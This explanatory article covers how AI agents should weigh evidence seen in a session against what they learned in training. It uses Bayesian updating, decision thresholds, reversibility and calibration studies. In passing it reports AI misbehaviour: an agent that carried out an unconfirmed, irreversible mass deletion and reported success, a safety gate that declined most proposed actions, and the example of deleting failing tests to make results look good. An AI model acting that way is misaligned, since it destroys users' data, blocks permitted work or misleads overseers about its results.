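# How Far AI Agents Should Trust What They Observe in a Session over What They Learned in Training

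## What a model brings to a session and what it learns there

A large language model is a program that predicts text. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, search the web or edit files as well as write answers. An agent's next action depends on what the model learned in training and on the text available to it at that moment. These two sources of information often agree. When they don't, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each, and it can make mistakes by trusting either one too much.

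A model's weights hold what it learned in training. They are billions of numbers that determine which text the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text, but in ordinary use, nothing that happens in a session changes them. A model's trained knowledge consists of the facts it can state without a supporting document. Papers call this parametric knowledge because weights are also called parameters. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text.

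A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the model's cutoff as June 2026, its release date as September 1, 2026, and its earliest retirement date as September 1, 2027. The model's training knowledge was therefore about two months out of date at release, and it will be at least fourteen months out of date by the time Anthropic retires the model.

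The other source of information is the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. For current Claude models the limit is a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the tool results, which are what comes back when the agent runs a command, opens a file or does a search. Anything in the window that bears on a question is in-context evidence. When a long session fills the window, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, which may drop details. A new session starts without any of this evidence unless the agent saved notes.

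In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from its input, with no change to its weights. In the textbook case, the model reads a few worked examples of a task in its prompt and then does the task itself. An agent also learns in context when it reads an error message and tries something else.

### A function that changed its name

People often use the Python library pandas to work with tables of data, known in pandas as "DataFrames". For years the function for applying an operation to every cell was `applymap`. In version 2.1.0 the developers renamed it `map`, as the pandas documentation records, and deprecated the old name, which still worked but was discouraged. They removed the old name in version 3.0.0, according to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026).

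Suppose a coding agent has to clean up a table and uses `applymap`, which it learned in training. Whether that is a mistake depends on which version of pandas is installed. Before version 2.1.0, only `applymap` works on a DataFrame. From 2.1.0 until 3.0.0, both `applymap` and `map` work, and from 3.0.0 onwards only `map` does. The agent can't tell from its training which version is installed. It also can't safely assume the newest one, because large projects upgrade their libraries rarely and deliberately, as *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) points out.

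A recent cutoff helps less than one might expect, because a model with training data up to June 2026 has seen about five months of text from after the removal and many years from before it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) notes that training collections mix old and current usage, and that models may keep recommending outdated functions after the library has changed. Cipollone and colleagues measured the effect on three other Python libraries. Even the strong models in their test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. The gap was widest for the newest releases, and closeness to the models' cutoffs did not explain it.

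Adding the required version number to the prompt made no measurable difference, while adding the documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. In principle, the version number determines which name is right, but using it requires knowing which names go with which versions. The models either lacked that knowledge or failed to use it. The value of a piece of text as evidence can therefore depend heavily on what the reader already knows and can apply.

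These tests allowed no tools or extended reasoning, so an agent that can look things up should do better, though how much better is less clear. An agent consults the documentation when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and it sees no sign of one when a familiar function still runs. In the pandas case, the old name kept working for years after the new one was introduced.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

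Probability theory offers a way to work out how much the agent should change its beliefs in response to evidence from the session. The prior is the probability the model gives a claim before seeing that evidence, and it comes mostly from training. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim after combining the prior with the evidence. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

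Take the claim "`applymap` no longer exists on this machine", and suppose the agent starts at 20%. It calls the function and gets an error: a DataFrame has no attribute `applymap`. If the claim is true, that error is practically certain. If it is false, something odd must have happened, such as a damaged installation; call that one chance in fifty. The likelihood ratio is then 50. (All of these numbers are invented.)

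posterior odds = 1/4 × 50 = 12.5
posterior probability = 12.5 / (12.5 + 1) ≈ 0.93

An agent that ends up about 93% confident that the function is gone has updated by the right amount. One that sees the error and still thinks the function is probably there, because pandas has always had it, is under-updating, which means changing its belief less than the evidence warrants. Over-updating means changing it more than the evidence warrants. Suppose that instead of the error the agent had only a user's remark, "I think they renamed that one", and that such a remark is twice as likely if the function is gone as if it isn't. The posterior probability that the function is gone is then one in three. An agent that replaces forty calls across the project because of that remark has over-updated, even if the user turns out to be right.

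How far a model departs from its trained knowledge should match the strength of the evidence in the session, so neither following the context nor sticking to that knowledge is an error in itself. Following the context is correct after the error message, but after the vague remark it is also correct to keep using `applymap` for the moment and check the version, which takes little effort.

An agent can start from a bad prior and still update from it correctly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found something like this in small open models, all of which leaned towards heads before seeing any coin flips. Most of the models' later deviation from the correct answer came from this prior rather than from how they updated on the flips.

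We can rarely put numbers on real cases, but some are clear enough to judge anyway. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven older models, with training data from 2023 or earlier, on 270 real library changes made later. When the prompt held only a short description of the change, the models ignored it in about 25% of their answers. With the full documentation added, the share fell to about 7%. In one failure, GPT-4o mini had the documentation for a new NumPy function, `unique_values`, but called the older `unique` and used the new name as a label for the result. It is hard to think of a sensible prior that would justify ignoring an explicit description of a library change, so a good part of that 25% looks like under-updating. Some of it may be incompetence, since even with the documentation, only 66% of the answers that adopted the change ran successfully.

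### Facts, the present situation and values

The priors discussed so far are beliefs about facts, where "belief" means the probability that a model's answers and actions imply. Training also gives a model assumptions about its current situation, and values or dispositions. Evidence does not bear on all of these in the same way.

Beliefs about facts are the simple case. Training text contains a lot of evidence about these facts, which concern the world in general, and new evidence in a session adds to it.

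Some assumptions are about the current session, such as today's date, the version of pandas on this machine, and whether the task is real or a test that the developers set up. Training can't supply these answers because the session hadn't happened yet. At best, it gives the model a reasonable range of expectations, and sometimes it leaves a bad habit instead, such as taking the training cutoff for today's date. For Claude Fable 5.1, that assumption has been wrong in every customer session since the release. A sensible prior would put the date anywhere from two months to well over a year after the cutoff. Such priors should be loose, so modest evidence should shift them a lot, and a reading from a reliable system clock should almost entirely replace a prior about the date. An agent may delete real records if it mistakes a live database for a practice copy, or refuse harmless work if it makes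 the opposite mistake.

Values are what the agent aims at, and dispositions are how it tends to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character the company wants its models to have, consists largely of factors and priorities for the model to weigh, partly so that it can act well in situations no rule anticipated. A likelihood ratio applies only to claims that are true or false, such as "`applymap` is gone", so it can't be applied to an instruction like "Don't delete a failing test just to make the results look good". If the agent finds that earlier programmers on the project routinely deleted failing tests, that is decent evidence about how the team works, and perhaps about what it will tolerate. The finding may rightly change what the agent proposes, but it isn't evidence that deleting the tests is honest.

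The line between what a model brings to a session and what it learns there isn't perfectly sharp. Anthropic explains the reasoning behind its document because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with it, which presumes that arguments can bear on values. But models also respond to long runs of examples, even when the examples aren't evidence of anything. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) filled prompts with up to 128 question-and-answer pairs that fit a particular personality, and the models' own answers shifted towards it. The process that lets an agent learn a new function name can also shift dispositions that its developers wanted to keep fixed.

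### Where the Bayesian reading came from

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the idea of applying Bayes' rule to in-context learning, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain how GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples although nobody had trained it to do so. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it would complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

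Their answer starts from the way documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts such text well must work out what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden something the concept. Given a prompt full of examples, the model does the same and infers the concept that the examples share:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

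In words, the model averages the predictions of every concept it has, weighting each by how probable the prompt makes it. As examples accumulate, one concept comes to dominate the average. The paper proves, for a simplified world of artificial documents, that the resulting predictions become as good as possible if the right concept is distinct enough from its rivals and was covered in training. The assumption about training matters a lot for the pandas agent. The model has met many projects that use an old version and can recognise another from a few files, but a function that appeared after the cutoff fits no pattern it has, so the proof does not cover that case.

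Bigelow and colleagues work with the same rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Evidence then adds up, but the probability does not rise in a straight line. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each observation doubles them, the probability is still only 3% after five observations, but it reaches 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. In the experiments, behaviour also changed slowly at first, then quickly around the halfway point, and then levelled off, although each example counted for less than the one before. So an agent that shows no change after five observations isn't necessarily ignoring them.

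Bayes' rule is a standard for how far an agent should revise its beliefs, whether or not the model carries out the rule internally. Gupta and colleagues claim only that a model's predictions can behave as if it did, and how closely they do so is a matter for experiment.

### The first few observations

An agent that opens an unfamiliar project knows a great deal about software but nothing about this project, which makes its first observations hard to weigh. The first three files it reads are a negligible sample compared with its training data, but they are the only information it has about this environment. The agent needs to know what this machine will accept, and its training data covers only what is usual elsewhere.

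The first files an agent reads may also be a poor sample. If the first three all use `applymap`, the machine may run an old version of pandas, or the agent may have started in the alphabetically first folder, which holds scripts that nobody has run since the upgrade. If one programmer copied all three files from a single template, they amount to little more than one observation. The output of a command that prints the installed version is also just one observation, but it is stronger evidence than a hundred old files, because the command would almost never print "3.0.0" on a machine with a different version.

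A few examples can improve a model's predictions or make them worse. In the coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues, as few as three flips brought predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, though even a hundred did not close the gap completely. Xie and colleagues reproduced two known oddities in their artificial setting: the order of the examples affected the result, and in some cases a model did better with no examples than with a few. Their theory suggests this may be because stringing separate examples together produces text unlike anything in training. Each example then adds noise as well as signal, and a handful may not add enough signal to make up for the noise.

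An agent's early conclusions also affect what it sees later. If it decides after three files that the old name is right, it will write new code with `applymap`, and that code enters the context window alongside the files. Ten minutes later the window holds a dozen uses of `applymap`, most of them the agent's own, which provide no more information about the machine than the original three.

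## Working out how far to update and when to act

Suppose an agent has a lookup tool that fetches customer records from a company's database, and expects it to work 95% of the time. In this session the first three calls all fail. The agent might now have mild doubts about the tool, or it might be almost certain that the tool is useless on this machine. Either can be the right response. It depends on how firmly the agent holds the figure of 95%, on what else it thinks could be going on, and on whether the three failures have a common cause. What to do next is a further question, because it also depends on what a mistake would cost. (The numbers in these worked examples are invented, as before.)

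### The weight of a prior

An expected success rate of 95% could rest on twenty remembered calls or on twenty thousand. Statisticians express how much evidence an expectation is worth as a number of imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts. For a success rate, they usually use the Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) spreads probability over the possible success rates roughly as if one had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, count this distribution as *a* + *b* observations. Beta(38, 2) is therefore centred on 38/40, or 95%, and has the weight of 40 trials.

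To update, the agent adds the real results to the imaginary ones, which is also the rule Gupta and colleagues used as the standard for their coin flips. Three failures turn Beta(38, 2) into Beta(38, 5):

expected success rate = 38 / (38 + 5) ≈ 0.88

The result is a weighted average of the old expectation (95%, with weight 40) and the new data (0%, with weight 3). Lowering the expectation to 50% would take 36 failures in a row. If the old expectation had a weight of only four trials, as in Beta(3.8, 0.2), the same three failures would lower it to 54%.

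Counting every past call in full gives past experience too much weight. Neuenschwander and colleagues explain the same problem in medicine, where researchers sometimes use patients from earlier trials to stand in for part of a new trial's control group. Trials differ in ways nobody fully knows, so a hundred earlier patients provide less information than a hundred new ones. They describe a trial of a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials supplied data on placebo, so the investigators could give placebo to just 6 patients and the drug to 24. The lookup tool may likewise have worked a thousand times on other machines, but none of those calls shows that anyone set it up properly on this one.

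### Leaving room for a broken tool

Most people who saw a tool fail three times out of three would suspect that it was broken and would think an estimated success rate of 88% far too high. The estimate stays high because of the prior's shape. Beta(38, 2) has a single hump near 95%, with less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of a success rate below 70%. An agent with this prior has to treat the failures as bad luck, because the prior all but rules out a broken tool.

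A mixture prior supplies one. Let the agent put 95% on "the tool works normally", with a success rate of 95%, and 5% on "the tool is broken here", with a success rate of 10%. Then it compares how well each hypothesis predicts three failures:

broken: 0.05 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0365
working: 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001
posterior for "broken" = 0.0365 / (0.0365 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.997

| Failures in a row | Expected success rate, Beta(38, 2) | Probability of "broken", mixture | Expected success rate, mixture |
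|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 91% |
| 1 | 93% | 49% | 54% |
| 2 | 90% | 94% | 15% |
| 3 | 88% | 99.7% | 10% |

(The calculation fixes the working tool's success rate at exactly 95%. If that rate is itself uncertain, as in Beta(38, 2), the final probability of "broken" is 99.1%.)

The two agents start with priors within a few points of each other and reach opposite conclusions. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but the first updates too little because it leaves out the hypothesis that this environment is different from the ones it knows, so the failures cannot raise that hypothesis's probability.

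The 5% also greatly reduces the weight of the prior as a whole. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software that can measure a mixture's weight by finding the simple prior with the same mean and variance. By that method, the mixture with Beta(38, 2) as its working part is worth about 1.4 trials, compared with 40 for Beta(38, 2) alone.

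Jaynes makes the same point with a factory example in the chapter *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* of *Probability Theory*, a standard text on Bayesian reasoning. An inspector has a box of widgets from one of eleven machines. Ten of the machines produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. If fifty widgets in a row are defective, a calculation with only these two possibilities makes it practically certain that a third of the box is defective, which nobody would believe. So Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, that something has gone badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective, and gives it a prior of one in a million. Eleven defective widgets in a row are enough to make it more likely than not. With more ordinary results its probability stays negligible, and in the long run it becomes the most probable hypothesis only if more than about 79% of the widgets are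 defective.

Including an unlikely alternative therefore does little harm when things are normal. A single successful call at the start would lower the probability of "broken" from 5% to about 0.6%.

The alternative hypothesis, that things are different here, has to make definite predictions. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that making this part of a mixture too vague strengthens the original prior, a result known as Lindley's paradox. An agent that tries to be open-minded by allowing for any outcome can therefore become more confident in what it already believed. Suppose a command normally takes 10 seconds, give or take one, and today it takes 14. If "different here" means any time up to 100 seconds, a 5% prior on it rises to about 80%. If it means any time up to a day, the 5% falls to about 0.5%, because spreading the probability over a whole day leaves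 almost none for times near 14 seconds.

### Three failures or one

The calculation multiplied the three failures together as separate pieces of evidence. That is valid if, once we know whether the tool is working or broken, one failure tells us nothing more about the next. If the network dropped for a minute and took all three calls with it, the second and third failures were bound to follow the first. The three then count as one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18:

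posterior odds = 1/19 × 18 ≈ 0.95
posterior probability of "broken" ≈ 0.49

So the same record supports either 99.7% or 49%, depending on whether the failures are independent, which the record may not show. Jaynes stresses that this independence is logical and doesn't have to be physical. Even if the calls don't affect each other, they are logically dependent if learning of one failure makes the next less surprising.

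Most cases lie in between. Suppose a working tool that has just failed has a 50% chance of failing again, because glitches tend to last. The second and third failures then each have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability that the tool is broken rises to about 75%. Before trying again, an agent should change whatever the failures might have in common, for example by waiting, asking for a different record or using another connection. If the agent started from 49%, one independent failure would raise the probability to about 94%, whereas ten more calls during the same network outage would leave it unchanged.

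Three observations can be enough when the hypotheses predict very different success rates, such as 95% and 10%. But if "different here" meant a 90% success rate, three failures would raise its probability from 5% to only 30%, so detecting a small difference takes more observations.

The first calls in a session can also fail for reasons that soon pass, such as a service that is still starting or a login that hasn't gone through. An agent that ignores this will update too far on early failures. Suppose a working tool fails 30% of the time on its first call. The first failure then has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and raises the probability that the tool is broken from 5% to 14%. A second failure after the start-up period, when a working tool fails only the usual 5% of the time, would raise it to about 74%.

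Selective evidence can mislead the agent more. Suppose the agent reads about the three failures in an error log. The log contains no successes, and a healthy tool that fails 5% of the time averages three errors per sixty calls. The relevant likelihood is the probability of finding these entries given how the log was compiled, so the agent needs to know how many calls were made. If someone may have picked the evidence to mislead, the agent should be more suspicious still. Choosing when to stop looking is less of a problem than it may seem, as long as the agent counts everything it saw. Jaynes points out that a zealot who intends to keep sampling until the data favour a false conclusion will almost never succeed.

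But if an agent wrongly gives up on a working tool, the mistake lasts, because without more calls it never sees the successes that would correct it. An agent that wrongly keeps using a broken tool soon sees more failures. A quick retry later in the session guards against abandoning a tool that works.

### From a probability to an action

According to Jaynes, how sure one must be before acting depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and the resources further tests would take. Probability theory alone doesn't determine that threshold, so he leaves it to decision theory.

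Suppose the agent's next job is to delete a folder of old data exports. If nobody needs the folder, deleting it gains 1. If somebody does, deleting it loses 100. Leaving it alone gains and loses nothing. With p as the probability of harm, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

which is negative once p passes 1/101, or about 1%. An agent can be 98% sure that the folder is useless and still be wrong to delete it.

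Doctors use the same calculation to decide when to treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor with no further tests available should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For the agent, stopping corresponds to treating. It saves 100 if the deletion is harmful (B) and forgoes 1 if it isn't (H), so the threshold is again 1/(1 + 100).

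The threshold depends on the values used to calculate it. If the harm from losing the folder were only 20, the agent could accept a risk of nearly 5%, but if it were 1,000, the agent could accept no more than 0.1%. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs harms against benefits. An agent also needs to know how the people it works for weigh them, since its own guess at the harm may be far off.

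They also warn against counting the same risk twice. If p is the chance that the folder is still in use, then 100 has to be the loss from deleting it while it is in use. Someone who reached 100 by discounting a larger loss because the folder probably isn't in use has already included p, and multiplying by p again makes the deletion look safer than it is.

### When to check first

The agent can often find out more before it decides. Suppose the probability of harm is 5%, and the agent can ask a colleague who certainly knows whether anyone needs the folder, but asking reduces utility by 0.1.

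continue: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05
stop: 0
check, then delete only if safe: 0.95 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.85

Checking is clearly the best choice at a 5% risk, and with these values it remains the best choice whenever p is between 0.1% and 90%. At 0.5%, for example, an agent following the 1% rule would go ahead, which is worth about 0.5, while asking first is worth about 0.9. The 1% threshold is therefore right only for an agent that has to decide now. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for doctors, who should order a test only when the probability of disease falls between them.

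A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. In a medical example from the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test would put the probability of disease at 98% and a normal one would leave it at 76%. A doctor who would treat at either probability learns nothing useful from the test. As Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance the information will change the choice.

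The proof assumes that the decision-maker will use the answer properly and that checking does not change the situation. Skyrms illustrates the second assumption with a film scene in which a man makes sure his last match is dry by striking it. An agent does much the same if it tests a deletion script by running it on the live database.

Real checks can also be wrong, which reduces their value and can eliminate it. If the colleague is right 90% of the time, whether or not the folder is safe to delete, hearing "it's safe" lowers the risk from 5% to 0.6%. That is below the threshold, so the check is still worth making, though its net value falls from 0.85 to about 0.26. If the colleague is right only 80% of the time, hearing "it's safe" leaves the risk at 1.3%, which is above the threshold. The agent should then refuse to delete the folder whatever the colleague says, so there is no point in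 asking.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that, with a fallible check that isn't too expensive, rising stakes take the same belief through three responses: go ahead, check, and decline without checking. Their example is an agent with a shipping address that it stored sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. In the folder example, with a 5% risk and a colleague who is right 90% of the time, the values come out like this:

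| Loss if harmful | Continue | Check first | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 | continue |
| 100 | −4.05 | 0.26 | 0 | check |
| 1,000 | −49.05 | −0.10 | 0 | stop |

In the last row even a reassuring answer would leave too much risk, so asking only wastes the 0.1.

Wang and colleagues built the idea into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. It estimates how likely each stored belief behind an action is to be wrong, and runs a check only when the result might change the decision. In a simulated test environment, it used 34% fewer resources on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through by the study's main measure. But AMV-Guard approved only 44% of the proposed actions, so its safety came in large part from declining the rest.

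The same reasoning applies to smaller choices, such as whether to answer a question from trained knowledge or look it up. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a correct answer a score of 1 if the model answers directly and a lower score if it searches first. If the lower score is 0.9 and the model would be right 95% of the time after searching, it should search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below about 86%. Asking the user is another way to check, but it interrupts them. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had agents weigh that interruption against the expected gain from asking in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. The method did at least as well as the best baselines tuned by hand for each task.

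### Actions that can and can't be undone

If the agent can restore the folder, the only harm from a wrong deletion is the work of restoring it. With that harm set at 1, the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. At a 5% risk, going ahead is worth 0.90, slightly more than the 0.85 from asking the reliable colleague first. Trying a reversible action is often the easiest way to find out whether it was right.

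This depends on the undo working. If there is a 10% chance that it fails and leads to the full loss of 100, the expected loss from a mistake is about 11. The threshold then drops to around 8%, and at a 5% risk, asking first is again the better choice.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email that people have already read fails the third condition, so no backup can undo it. The paper's experiments also show that an undo that looks complete can do new damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but deleted what a colleague had added since. Dropping a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before, but erased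 a row that someone else had entered in the meantime.

A cautious gate can also interrupt harmless work. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded sessions, their gate would have requested approval about 1.6 times per session, and people who get that many requests may stop reading them.

Irreversible actions make waiting more valuable. The OECD uses the term quasi-option value for what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible step while learning more. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is something to learn. If the colleague who knows about the folder is back tomorrow, the agent can ask then and still delete it, but if it deletes the folder today, the colleague's answer will come too late. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies conditions under which the usual argument for waiting fails. For an agent, the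 obvious exception is when the delay itself does irreversible harm, for example because data is leaking or the last good backup is about to expire. "Stop" is then worth much less than the zero in the tables above.

Some agents skip this reasoning altogether. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions went from archiving a limited set of items to mass deletion, which should have made the agent suspect a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion and reported success without asking for confirmation or mentioning that it couldn't be undone.

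### Objections

The 5% prior on "broken" is often little better than a guess, but the conclusion may not depend on it much. After three independent failures, a prior of 1% gives a posterior of 98%, a prior of 20% gives 99.9%, and even a prior of 0.1% gives 85%. Exact priors matter more when deciding whether to act, because a 0.5% risk and a 5% risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A quick, reliable check helps here, because it was the best choice at every probability from 0.1% to 90%.

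Statisticians in drug development face the same complaint, and one of their answers is to limit the influence of any single prior. The software package *bayprior* (2026) mixes the experts' prior with a vague one, at a weight of 20% in its worked example, and tests whether the data conflict with the mixture. Another option is to use a range of priors instead of a single number, which represents ignorance more accurately. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to such ranges under plausible decision rules, so an agent that uses them may have reason to turn down a free check.

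The likelihoods are guesses too, since nobody has measured how often broken lookup tools fail. If a broken tool fails 50% of the time instead of 90%, the probability that the tool is broken after three failures is still 98%. If we instead change only the working tool's failure rate, from 5% to 15%, the probability is 92%. The assumption of independence made a much bigger difference, so an agent should focus its effort there. With enough records of past cases, developers can estimate some of these numbers, as Wang and colleagues did for the chance that a stored belief is wrong.

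The arithmetic of updating need not be an obstacle. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. But running code won't help an agent that starts with the wrong likelihoods.

The hardest objection to answer is that the true explanation may not be among the hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses it is given, however poorly they fit the evidence. Suppose the lookup tool fails ten times in twenty calls. The mixture from earlier then gives "broken" a probability of 97%, although a broken tool, which fails 90% of the time, would produce exactly ten failures only about six times in a million. "Broken" gets 97% because the result is even less likely under "working". The real explanation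 may be that the tool can't read half of the customer records, which neither hypothesis covers.

As a partial remedy, the agent can check how well the leading hypothesis predicted the data, as well as whether it beat its rivals. If every hypothesis did badly, the agent should look for a new one, in this case by comparing the records that failed with those that didn't. Until it has one, it should prefer actions it can undo. It could also keep a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something else is going on", with a small prior, though a very vague one runs into Lindley's paradox and may never win. A catch-all that wins too easily is also dangerous, because an agent that can always blame a surprising result on some unnamed fault will learn very little from surprises. Jaynes warns against a reasoner that turns sceptical, outside its makers' control, when told a startling, true and important fact.

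## Measuring whether a model updates too much or too little

The coding agent in the pandas example put 20% on the claim that `applymap` was gone, and the error message should have taken it to about 93%. Suppose a real model in the same position answers 60%. It has moved the right way, but not far enough. Log odds, in which evidence simply adds up, show how far short it fell:

warranted movement = log 50 ≈ 3.9
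actual movement = log(0.60/0.40) − log(0.20/0.80) ≈ 1.8
actual / warranted ≈ 0.46

A ratio of 1 is correct, a lower ratio means the model updated too little, and a higher ratio means it updated too much. An answer of 99.9% would give a ratio of about 2.1.

One answer reveals little about how a model usually updates, so researchers repeat the measurement over hundreds of cases. Six studies have done this, and their results conflict on whether models update too much or too little. The results differ partly because the studies used different models and tasks, and partly because they measured updating in different ways.

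### Setting the prior and presenting the evidence

The cleanest design puts the prior in the prompt. Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a test whose prompt describes eight fictional classes of protein. It gives a prior probability for each class and the exact distributions of results for six possible experiments. Every world has new names and numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answer. After each experiment, the model states its probability for every class, and a program computes the exact posterior as the Bayesian reference.

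A model doesn't always adopt a prior stated in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues first measured what their models expected of a coin by trying 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Then they added a sentence giving the coin's actual rate of heads. Models without instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) largely ignored it and kept giving heads a probability of 60–80%. An experimenter should therefore ask the model for a probability before showing it any evidence, because otherwise an error in the prior will look like an error in updating.

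In many tasks nobody knows the likelihoods. For a game of 20 Questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues had the model estimate them by judging how well each answer fitted each animal. They used Bayes' rule to combine these judgements and compared the result with the model's overall estimate. This tests only whether the model is consistent with itself, so a model that is wrong about which animals swim could still pass.

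A test should present evidence in steps, because a correct final answer can hide errors that cancelled out along the way. The evidence should also vary in strength, since a test with only strong evidence can't show whether the model tells strong from weak. The format of the evidence can also affect a model's answers. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed models the same coin flips either one per conversational turn or all in a single prompt. The smaller models gave visibly different answers in the two formats, and the gap shrank in larger models.

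### Scoring the answers

When there are several hypotheses, a common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the reference's probabilities and q for the model's,

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. The divergence is zero if the two agree everywhere, and it becomes very large if the model all but rules out something that is still fairly probable under the reference. Filbry and colleagues chose this order of p and q for that reason: in science, dropping a live hypothesis too early usually does more harm than keeping a dead one too long. They also raised any probability below one in a million to that level, because a flat zero would make the divergence infinite.

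KL divergence measures the size of an error but not its direction. In the pandas example, the answer of 60% has a divergence of 0.28 and the answer of 99.9% has one of 0.25. The scores are almost the same, although the first answer updated far too little and the second updated too much.

To find whether a model updates too much or too little, researchers plot its actual movements in log odds against the warranted ones and fit a straight line, whose slope serves the same purpose as the ratio above. They also compute the correlation, which measures how closely the updates follow the evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) introduced this correlation as the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. A study needs both numbers. A model that makes exactly half of every warranted update has a slope of 0.5 and a perfect correlation, so doubling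 its updates would correct it. Rescaling would not correct a model whose updates have little to do with the evidence.

### Tests that need no reference

Some tests measure only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives 60% to A and 50% to B, when exactly one of them must happen. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket on A for 0.60 and a ticket on B for 0.50, with the winning ticket paying 1. The model pays 1.10 and gets back 1, so it loses 0.10 whichever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever probabilities break the basic rules of probability theory.

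Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in 30 sets of forecasts about future events. They checked that the probabilities of exclusive alternatives added up to 100%, that a broad event was at least as probable as a narrower one inside it, and that two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When the models answered each question in a fresh chat, more than half of the sets failed for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered the questions in one chat, failures fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set for Gemma 4 31B. So a prior from one chat and a posterior from another may not belong to the same body of beliefs, and the difference between them isn't purely the effect of the evidence.

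Coherence is only a minimum, since a model that never changed its mind could pass. Another test follows beliefs over time. A rational agent can't predict which way its next update will go, because if it expected to become more confident, it would have reason to be more confident already. Take the pandas agent just before it calls the function:

chance of an error = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.216, which would take it to 92.6%
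chance of no error = 0.784, which would take it to 0%
average = 0.216 × 0.926 + 0.784 × 0 = 0.20

If an agent updates correctly, the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, equals its current belief. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The agent may be able to predict the size of its next update, but not whether the update will raise or lower its belief on average.

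Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this into two measurements in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. The first relates each update to the belief before it. If high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, the model has been updating too much. If high beliefs tend to rise further, the model is entrenching, which means drifting towards what it already thought. The second compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. If movement is the squared change in p and uncertainty is p(1 − p), a rational agent's movement equals its reduction in uncertainty on average. (Both are 0.145 in the pandas example.) Extra movement is a sign of over-updating.

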